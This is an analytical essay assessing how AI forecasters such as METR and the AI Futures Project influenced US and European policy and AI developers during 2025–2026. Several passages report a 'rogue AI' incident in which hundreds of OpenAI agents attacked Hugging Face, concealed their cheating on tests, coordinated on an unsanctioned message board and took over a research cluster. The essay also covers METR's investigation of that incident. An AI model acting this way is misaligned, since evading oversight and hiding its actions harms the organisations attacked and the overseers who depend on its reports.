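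The last row most closely matches Kokotajlo's first request. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reported that the July version already called for audits and transparency reports. Lau and colleagues, citing *Politico*, write that Trahan's new version would also expand safety incident reporting and require companies to disclose how AI systems help build new models.

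Kokotajlo may have contributed to this change, but so may several others. METR's president, Chris Painter, testified beside him and also asked for more disclosure, and on 5 November METR published its findings on AI-driven research at Anthropic. Long before either of them testified, Representative Nathaniel Moran asked about the risks of automating AI research at a House hearing in June 2025, according to Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI*. A draft of Trahan's bill from September would help to settle the matter, because the testimony can't have been the reason for the change if that draft already covered AI that builds AI.

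Kokotajlo's second request has had less success. None of the bills in the table would limit the share of computing power that a company may spend on AI research. The Sanders and Casar bill comes nearest. It would also pause work on systems trained with more than 10^25 operations until a federal review process was running, according to Landes in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban as Democrats Prepare to Take Control*. But it would limit the size of a training run, not how a company divides its chips, and Sanders and Casar had announced their plans almost four weeks before the hearing.

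Other Democrats produced proposals in October. Andy Kim, the senior Democrat on Hawley's subcommittee, introduced a bill on AI risk with two colleagues. PYMNTS's *AI Safety Regulations Gain Momentum in Congress Ahead of Midterms* connected the bill to executives' warnings and voters' anxiety. A week after the hearing, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee released a plan to deal with "catastrophic" AI risks (Grande, 2026, *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*). Kim had heard Kokotajlo in person, so the hearing may have influenced his bill, but it is less likely to have prompted the Commerce plan because senators' staff rarely write a comprehensive plan in a week.

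Kokotajlo also spoke by video to the New York City Council on 5 October. He again asked for transparency and a slower pace, according to dpa-AFX's *AI Researchers Warn Of Catastrophic Risks During New York City Council Hearing* (2026). Dugan reported in *NYC Lawmakers Grill AI Executives and Former Employees as City Weighs Guardrails* that the council was already considering whistleblower protections and a city-run "kill switch", and had scheduled 14 panels with dozens of speakers. With so many speakers, it would be hard to trace a law to Kokotajlo unless he had said something quite distinctive.

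METR had a clearer effect on the Senate hearing than the AI Futures Project did. Painter could tell the senators that about 700 of OpenAI's agents had taken part in the attack and that agents had then spent days trying to hide their cheating on the tests. *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* (Krishnan, 2026) reports that several lawmakers backed his call for more public reporting of such incidents, although the hearing ended without agreement on what to do next. These lawmakers may already have favoured disclosure, but METR at least gave them facts that few people outside OpenAI could have supplied.

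### A British institute and a METR-style measure

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, tracks AI's progress in hacking with a measure much like METR's time horizon. In December 2025 it reported that the horizon for hacking tasks was doubling about every eight months.

An institute organising its results this way is stronger evidence of influence than an official reading a report, because it affects what the government measures and what ministers see. The measure is unusual enough to trace to METR, though METR didn't invent every part of it. Before METR published its first paper on time horizons, researchers who tested AI on hacking competitions were already rating problems by how long the first human team took to solve them. The institute is also one of METR's donors, so the two organisations knew each other's work well.

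It is less clear what the British government has done differently as a result. No British law makes an AI company's duties depend on a time horizon, and the institute would presumably have tested the same models anyway and reported their progress in another unit. Still, METR's work is probably easier for a government to use than a forecast, because a civil servant can adopt a measurement without committing to a date for AGI.

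### Brussels

The Centre for Future Generations briefed officials in private, so much of its influence would be hard to see from outside. European institutions may now take AGI seriously, as the centre claims, but that doesn't show that the centre caused the change.

The centre's proposal for a "CERN for AI" is a better test of its influence. The centre wanted Europe to pool its money in an AI laboratory similar to CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, and published a first version of the proposal in September 2024. In February 2025 Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, compared a new plan for very large AI data centres to a "CERN for AI".

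The shared phrase doesn't show that the centre influenced von der Leyen. She had already proposed a European AI research council modelled on CERN in July 2024, two months before the centre published its proposal, and European researchers had been calling for a CERN for AI for years. Her data centres also differed from the laboratory the centre had in mind. The centre may still have helped keep the idea under discussion or supplied details to people working on it.

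Von der Leyen also used a forecast in May 2025, when she said that AI had once been expected to approach human reasoning around 2050 but was now expected to do so in 2026. A group of scientists later asked her to retract the claim, complaining that it relied on statements by the heads of AI companies. If they were right about her sources, an extremely short timeline reached the Commission's president without help from any forecasting nonprofit.

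### Hacks, resignations and voters

The strongest competing explanation for what Congress did in 2026 is that AI agents attacked real organisations. Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler cited the Hugging Face incident when they announced the Stop Rogue AI Act. Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted to add rules on containing AI to the FRONTIER Act because of the incident, according to *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026). The incident explains why Congress was talking so much about agents that escape, but not the audits in the FRONTIER Act, which came from an earlier and broader bill.

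Then people in the industry began to raise the alarm. Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, quit on 8 September and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives", according to The Straits Times' *Alarm over AI grows as a divided US Congress struggles to act*. Four days later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI development, and the heads of OpenAI and xAI agreed with him. An official might reasonably find that request more persuasive from these executives than from a nonprofit.

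Rob Wiblin, who hosts the *80,000 Hours* podcast and wants a slowdown, thinks the Hugging Face attack and Coxon's resignation did more than anything else to build support in Congress. He credits these two events rather than people who forecast AGI, even though he has reason to favor the forecasters.

Politicians' own explanations are not always reliable evidence of influence, however. After Coxon's resignation, Sanders quoted a warning from inside the industry and said "that is why" he would soon introduce his bill, according to Common Dreams. But he and Casar had announced their plans for it five days before Coxon quit, so Coxon gave Sanders a better argument for what he already planned to do. If Sanders had quoted *AI 2027* instead, the nonprofit that published it would have been tempted to claim the bill as a success.

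Casar also drew his reasons from the industry and its accidents. In a letter asking the Speaker of the House for hearings, Casar, Ramirez and colleagues warned that an AI incident could lead to a much larger catastrophe, and cited AI executives' predictions of mass unemployment. They also wanted Americans to hear from independent experts. That request gives the nonprofits an opportunity, but it doesn't show that any of them had persuaded the lawmakers.

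Public opinion pushed in the same direction. Wiblin cites polling in which four in five Americans wanted to keep AI safety rules even if they slowed development, and 67% thought AI was advancing too quickly. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports an exit poll after the November elections in which 56% of voters said AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their choice. That question combined AI with data centres, and Landes points out that local campaigns against data centres were mostly about electricity bills, noise and strain on infrastructure, which voters can object to without having thought about superintelligence.

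The forecasters may still have influenced governments indirectly. Some of the people who raised the alarm in September had probably read their work, and METR helped to establish what happened at Hugging Face. Senators who had already heard that AI might escape control may also have reacted to the attack differently from those who hadn't, but nobody has interviewed enough of them to know.

### Fear can also speed up the race

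Other advocates warned Congress about superintelligence well before Kokotajlo testified. At a June 2025 hearing of a House committee on competition with China, Mark Beall (2025) told members that America was in two races, one for commercial dominance and one towards superintelligence. Representative Dusty Johnson said the testimony had probably "scared the hell out of many of these committee members".

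According to the transcript from the U.S. House of Representatives (2025), Johnson then turned to how the US could win, asking where it should put its data centres and whether too much attention to safety would slow the country down. Thomas Mahnken, another witness, answered "Absolutely". Representative Ritchie Torres compared the race for superintelligence to the Manhattan Project and said that the first country to get there would probably be the superpower of the century. Jack Clark of Anthropic argued that safer products would help American companies compete, and Johnson said he wanted to believe him.

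This is a serious problem for anyone who hopes that a forecast of imminent superintelligence will lead governments to slow down. Beall clearly affected the discussion, and at least some members seem to have left more worried. But someone who believes that superintelligence is near and decisive has a strong reason to want to get it first. A nonprofit could therefore convince an official of its views about AI and make the policy it opposes more likely.

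Industry lobbyists also encourage this conclusion. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how technology companies have used fear of China in advertisements, policy papers and hearings to argue for less regulation and more military contracts. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, told Transformer that people in Washington can get anything done by attaching the word "China" to it.

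### The White House

President Trump has shown no sign of accepting the forecasters' advice. Two days after Amodei's essay, he wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". He has described AI as a contest that America must not lose.

The Trump administration became somewhat more active during 2026. In early August it introduced a voluntary security review of advanced models before their release. In September the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed an accord with Trump under which internal and external auditors would assess safety. The accord is also voluntary, and Trump has encouraged "self-policing", according to Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). Senator Richard Blumenthal said at the September hearing that companies that were only "morally bound" could simply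 stop being so.

Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen have publicly supported outside audits, but so have many people who disagree with them about nearly everything else. The accord is therefore weak evidence of any one group's influence. It also followed two months of alarming news about AI agents, and its terms were acceptable to the companies that signed it. A binding limit on AI research would have been much stronger evidence of the forecasters' influence, because few others were asking for one and the administration had strong reasons to refuse.

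### After the November elections

Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to Lau and colleagues. This makes an AI law more likely, but the president could still veto it. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house, or 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if everyone votes. Even if every Democrat voted to override, the party would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. Some Republicans might join them on liability or incident reporting, but that many seem very unlikely to support a ten-year delay.

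The Cato Institute's *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* supports the veto as protection against heavy regulation, and calls for any new law to define exactly when the government may act. Anthropic has already offered legislators a draft that does this, defining a catastrophic risk as one of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage. A company that can give a busy committee a finished draft has an advantage over a nonprofit that presents its proposal as a story.

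Since the election, House members from both parties have also started an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which has more than two dozen members. Moran, who asked about automated AI research in June 2025, is one of its three leaders. The caucus plans to help write bills and to respond quickly when AI systems malfunction, which would give METR and the AI Futures Project people to contact after the next incident. Representative Yassamin Ansari has gone further and called for a pause, a new federal department for AI and a permanent ban on superintelligence. Her proposals are closer to those of Sanders and Casar than to Plan A, which would allow superintelligence once researchers had shown it to be safe.

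Wiblin expects Congress to do much more after another shocking incident, and wants people to draft good laws now, while they have time to think. Kokotajlo has a similar hope for Plan A. Wiblin also warns that the legislators who join the debate then will know less about AI, and that the public will want a simple message. A plan with a rising ceiling on AI capabilities, licensed data centres and more than a dozen supplements would be hard to explain in the week after such an incident.

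Hearings are a more immediate opportunity because they don't need the president's signature. Wiblin suggests making company staff say under oath which models they are training, how much computing power they are using and what happened when a swarm of agents took over one of OpenAI's research clusters. Kokotajlo asked for this kind of transparency in September. He also wants to cut the share of a company's chips that goes to AI research from about 50% to 10%. It would be unusual for a committee to demand that figure, and the committee's staff could say where they got the question.

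## Influence on AI developers

Developers are a tempting audience for forecasters because they can act without waiting for a hearing or a law. OpenAI or Anthropic could cut the share of its chips that goes to AI research within a month, and a chief executive can delay a training run on her own authority. A senator who wanted to require such a delay would need votes from dozens of colleagues and usually the president's signature.

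Developers also hold most of the evidence that forecasters need. Sarma and colleagues list internal productivity figures, logs of code changes and analyses of research projects as the most informative data on AI's role in AI research, all of which belong to the companies. Developers used to publish more. Fist and colleagues point out that OpenAI described the design, training and data of its GPT-3 model in detail in 2020. Now a single disclosure can overturn a forecast, as METR's findings at Anthropic did in November 2026. Forecasters who offend a developer may therefore lose access to evidence they need for their next forecast.

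Many of the forecasters' readers work at these companies, and Kokotajlo used to. When he left OpenAI in 2024, he was prepared to lose shares worth $2 million rather than accept a clause that would have stopped him criticising the company, according to Qubit's *Kánaán, világvége vagy totális diktatúra?*, a Hungarian news report. This probably makes former colleagues more willing to listen to him. But they see new models before he does, so they are likely to learn less from a forecast than a senator would.

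### METR's number in Amodei's essay

Developers use METR's measurements. METR tests many models before or around their release, and Anthropic's publications have cited the growth in the length of tasks that AI models can complete. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January 2026, Amodei argued that powerful AI could be as little as one or two years away. As a sign of progress, he mentioned METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.5 could do about four hours of human work with 50% reliability.

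Amodei has far more data on Opus 4.5 than METR does, so he presumably quoted METR because readers trust an outsider's figure more than a company's own. This is good evidence that the industry accepts METR's numbers, but it does little to show that METR changed his mind. He noted that he had already given the one-to-two-year estimate in a 2024 essay, and METR published its first paper on time horizons in 2025. He seems to have used the measurement to support a view he already held, a use that Carol Weiss called ammunition.

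A company rule that took effect when a model reached a particular time horizon would be stronger evidence of influence. If Anthropic promised extra security for any model with a 40-hour time horizon, METR's measurements would affect what the company did as well as how it argued.

### Six days at OpenAI

METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack shows in unusual detail what access to a developer involves. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, worked at OpenAI's offices on three visits between 29 July and 16 August 2026. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) covers more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents under investigation had posted on an unsanctioned message board, and about 1,300 transcripts of those agents' actions and reasoning. This was far too much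 for the researchers to read, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

OpenAI set the terms:

- It limited the investigation to events between 26 June and 13 July. This left out earlier incidents during training and the later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure.
- The investigators did not assess how OpenAI was conducting its own investigation or what it planned to fix.
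- OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report. The investigators had quoted the agents' raw reasoning more than 100 times in a private version, and OpenAI allowed 30 quotations in the public one.

METR took no fee, but it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

Kokotajlo complained to the Senate about both the investigation's scope and its six-day length. The complaint about length is weaker, because the investigators had originally planned two days on site and OpenAI invited them back twice. The first return visit was to clear up questions about the data, and the second was to give them a fuller set of transcripts because they had pointed out gaps. Providing the fuller transcripts is a small but clear case of influence, since the report records both METR's criticism and OpenAI's response.

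The limits on scope are more serious. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR thinks a full investigation should examine whether particular training runs caused the misbehaviour and whether the developer's planned fixes would work. It accepts that this could take weeks or months. At OpenAI, METR could hardly answer either question, because the training incidents and the planned fixes were out of scope.

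Wijk and colleagues also admit in a footnote that they worried about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected some of their judgment calls during drafting and redaction. They stand by their conclusions, but OpenAI still had some influence over a report about itself, even where it removed nothing. One reader, commenting on the version posted to LessWrong, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, blamed OpenAI's terms rather than METR. The reader suggested a law that would require, after serious incidents, the kind of access that the US National Transportation Safety Board gets after a plane crash.

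METR's later investigation at Anthropic lasted longer, but outsiders can check less of it:

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | One attack by AI agents | How much AI was speeding up research |
| Duration | Six days on site, within about four weeks from first visit to publication | 11 weeks |
| Redactions | Nothing important to the conclusions, except where the report notes it | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |

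Access can also change the forecasters' views. Ajeya Cotra, who wrote the biological anchors forecast in 2020, was one of the investigators at OpenAI. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, written in a personal capacity for Planned Obsolescence, she called the attack "a major warning shot" and feared it might be the last.

### The employees' letter

In July 2026, more than a thousand people who work at AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter asking governments to "pace" AI development. Some wanted a slowdown soon, while others wanted only to have the option. Danny Sawyer of Google thought a careless attempt at pacing could do more harm than good, but he signed because he would rather plan before a crisis than improvise during one.

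*Pacing the Frontier*, by akrolsmir (2026), a user of the code-sharing site GitHub, reproduces the list of signatories as it stood on 28 July. The list had 1,134 entries, 267 of them anonymous. The signatories included 533 employees of Anthropic, 330 of OpenAI, 191 of Google and 62 of Meta. Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI had signed.

The letter came out in the same month as Plan A, and some signatories have worked with forecasters. Joe Carlsmith of Anthropic had reviewed *AI 2027*. Dean W. Ball, now at OpenAI, had developed proposals with Kokotajlo for more openness at AI companies, which they discussed in The Cognitive Revolution's *AGI Lab Transparency Requirements & Whistleblower Protections*. Forecasters' ideas could have reached both men through this work, but that doesn't establish that either signed because of a forecast. Someone who agrees to review a story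 about AI catastrophe is probably already worried about it.

The 70 public comments are more useful because many of the signatories explained their reasons. No commenter named METR, Epoch AI or *AI 2027*. They wrote mostly about the race between companies and countries, the speed of progress, and AI that improves itself. Several described their own experience. Nicholas Joseph, who leads the first stage of model training at Anthropic, wrote that the models do more of the work every month. His colleague Alex Cloud reported no longer writing code. Stephanie Chan of Google wrote that the speed of AI progress keeps surprising her, however often she updates her predictions. A data engineer at Meta cited the Hugging Face attack.

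People who write only a few sentences rarely list their sources, so forecasts may have influenced commenters who didn't mention them. If, for illustration, one in five people persuaded by a forecast would name the forecaster, the chance that none would do so is less than one in 1,000 if forecasts had persuaded half of the 70 commenters, and 21% if they had persuaded a tenth. The comments are therefore good evidence against a dominant influence but weak evidence against a modest one.

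The forecasters may also have shaped how these people think without getting credit. Several commenters worried about an "intelligence explosion", the central event of *AI 2027*, but the mathematician I. J. Good had already written about that idea in the 1960s. An anonymous Anthropic employee wrote that people inside the companies debate whether AI will advance itself beyond human control in two years or four. These dates are close to the AI Futures Project's, but company researchers could easily have influenced the project instead, since Kokotajlo's team also takes note of their predictions.

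### Promises to pace the frontier

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September. He proposed that outside "embedded evaluators" work inside AI companies, that the companies coordinate the pace of progress, and that governments cooperate globally. He committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators without waiting for anyone else. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, and that Elon Musk posted "Dario is right".

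Amodei had worried about the pace of AI well before September. In June, before the Hugging Face attack and the employees' letter, he compared political institutions to Treebeard, the walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. Jacob Coxon's resignation four days before the September essay may help explain when Amodei published it, but it can't explain why he was worried.

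| Step | Evidence that a nonprofit contributed | Other explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Employees sign the letter | Personal ties, and Plan A came out in the same month | Their own experience of fast progress, the race, the Hugging Face attack |
| Amodei calls for pacing | He had cited METR's measurements in January | He had long expected fast progress, and had already signed the letter |
| Anthropic promises embedded evaluators | METR had published its OpenAI investigation 17 days earlier | Pressure from Congress and the public after the attack |
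| OpenAI makes the same promise | METR had already worked at its offices | Its main rival had just promised it |

METR is the group most likely to have influenced the promise of embedded evaluators. It had shown at OpenAI that outsiders could examine sensitive material without stopping the company's work, and its complaints about missing data supported the case for longer access. It may also have been working at Anthropic before the promise was made. If METR's 11 weeks there ran up to publication on 5 November, they began around 20 August, about three weeks before Amodei's essay. In that case, METR's work there could have helped inspire the promise, but the promise would also have changed less than it appeared to, because Anthropic would already have been giving evaluators access. Early drafts of the essay, or messages between METR and Anthropic from August, would help show how much METR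 contributed.

The AI Futures Project has a weaker claim to influence. It had argued for openness in Plan A, but others had too, and Kokotajlo's Senate testimony came 18 days after the essay, too late to have influenced it.

Embedded evaluators can tell the public more about how fast a company is moving, but they don't slow it down. Kokotajlo told the senators that Amodei, Altman and Musk had agreed to pace frontier AI development but hadn't yet meaningfully done so. He judges this by whether progress towards automated AI research slows at Anthropic and OpenAI. METR's November report found an acceleration at Anthropic, but its figure covers about a year, so a slowdown in the last few weeks might not show up.

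The test is also flawed because a trend can slow when chips run short or the next problem is harder, and a company could then take credit for restraint it never showed. An evaluator would need to check whether the company had moved staff or computing power away from automating research.

### A show of hands

Kokotajlo has polled an audience on how much an AI company would slow down voluntarily. According to Qubit, he said on the *Diary of a CEO* podcast that he gave a talk to about 100 people, some 40% of whom worked at frontier AI companies, and asked for a show of hands on two questions: how many months ahead of its rivals a company would be when it fully automated its AI research, and how much of that lead it would give up to proceed more safely. The typical answers were three months and a third of the lead, which implies a slowdown of about one month.

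The show of hands at Kokotajlo's talk is weak evidence about what companies would do. People who come to hear him probably share some of his worries, and they could see how others voted. More than half of the audience didn't work at a frontier company. Those who did were guessing what their employers would decide, and few of them would make the decision. The typical answers are also Kokotajlo's own summary.

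The audience may even have been repeating his own work. Three months is at the low end of the lead described in *AI 2027*, but the AI Futures Project later estimated that the real lead at the end of 2025 was at most two months, a third of which would be about three weeks.

The show of hands is even weaker evidence of the forecasters' influence, since nobody knows what these people would have answered before they had heard of Kokotajlo. An anonymous survey of employees at each company, before and after a talk, would be more informative. The show of hands is consistent with what some signatories of the employees' letter wrote. Leo Gao of OpenAI wanted companies and countries to coordinate because he thought none would stop unilaterally. Chan mentioned antitrust law as one obstacle to coordination.

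### Moore's law and the charge of speeding up the race

A forecast can also influence developers in a way the forecasters don't want. If a respected group predicts superintelligence in 2027, investors may put more money into AI companies, and talented researchers may leave other fields to work at these companies. A company that is behind may shorten its safety testing because it fears being late.

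Suppose a large data centre takes two years to build. A company that expects AGI in 2040 loses little by waiting a few years to start, but one that expects it in 2029 has to start by 2027, and so do any rivals who believe the same forecast. Here reflexivity makes the forecast more likely to come true, because the extra computing power makes AGI arrive sooner than it would have without the published forecast.

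Sarma and colleagues use Moore's law to explain the effect. Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, observed in 1965 that the number of components on a computer chip was doubling at a steady rate. The industry gradually turned his observation into a plan. In the 1990s the Semiconductor Industry Association used it as the baseline for its roadmaps, so that companies, investors and governments could prepare for the same advances at the same time. A chipmaker that missed the schedule would fall behind those that kept to it. Moore said in 1996 that once something like this is established, "it becomes more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy".

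METR's time horizon resembles Moore's law more closely than any AGI date does, because developers could use it as a near-term target. If the horizon doubles every four months, an engineering manager can work out what her next model should achieve and see whether she is keeping up, whereas a date such as 2027 gives her nothing to aim for this spring. It would be unfortunate if developers began using a safety group's chart as their schedule. In his January essay, Amodei used METR's figure as evidence of progress rather than as a target.

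Forecasters can reply that the companies were racing anyway. Kokotajlo told the senators that OpenAI and Anthropic already plan to reach superintelligence by automating AI research. If developers know this and the public doesn't, a forecast mainly informs people who might want to slow the race down. The anonymous Anthropic employee found that many politicians still suspect AI's capabilities are just marketing, which supports this argument.

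A shared forecast might also help rivals agree to slow down. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed the employees' letter because it would help establish "common knowledge" that coordination might be necessary. A company that knows its rivals are also worried has less reason to assume an agreement is hopeless. Sarma and colleagues accept that shared timelines can help people coordinate safety research and regulation.

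*AI 2027* probably didn't draw Anthropic into the race to build AGI, because the company's chief executive expected powerful AI soon before the forecast existed. But a forecast might draw in an investor who had never considered AGI, or a student choosing between biology and machine learning.

### Telling the two effects apart

Comparing what companies spend before and after a forecast won't show whether the forecast influenced them, because forecasters usually revise their forecasts when AI changes. In November 2026, for example, the AI Futures Project changed its forecast dates just after METR reported on Anthropic. If investors rushed to buy chips that month, they could have been reacting to the new dates, the METR report, or something they had heard from the companies.

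Researchers could instead study forecasts that changed because the forecaster had made a mistake. In July 2025, for instance, Eli Lifland pushed back his AGI date partly because of corrections to the model that titotal had criticised. To the extent that corrections caused the change, it contained no news about AI, so any reaction would have been to the forecast itself. But few investors probably noticed this change, so a lack of reaction would prove little.

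To test how forecasts affect career choices, researchers could randomly assign machine learning students to read either a short-timeline or a long-timeline forecast, then ask a year later which jobs they had applied for. If the short forecast led more students to apply to teams that build more capable models, that would support the charge that such forecasts speed up AI development, whereas more applications to safety teams would support the forecasters. The short forecast might well increase both, and the researchers would then have to estimate whether the extra safety work made up for the faster development.

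The best evidence of how forecasts affect developers' spending and strategy would be the documents that executives and investors read before making decisions. If a memo cited *AI 2027* as a reason to order more chips, it would support critics who say that forecasts speed up AI development. A memo citing METR's measurements as a reason to delay a release would support the forecasters' view that their work encourages caution. Developers hold most of these documents, but a lawsuit or a congressional subpoena could make some of them public.
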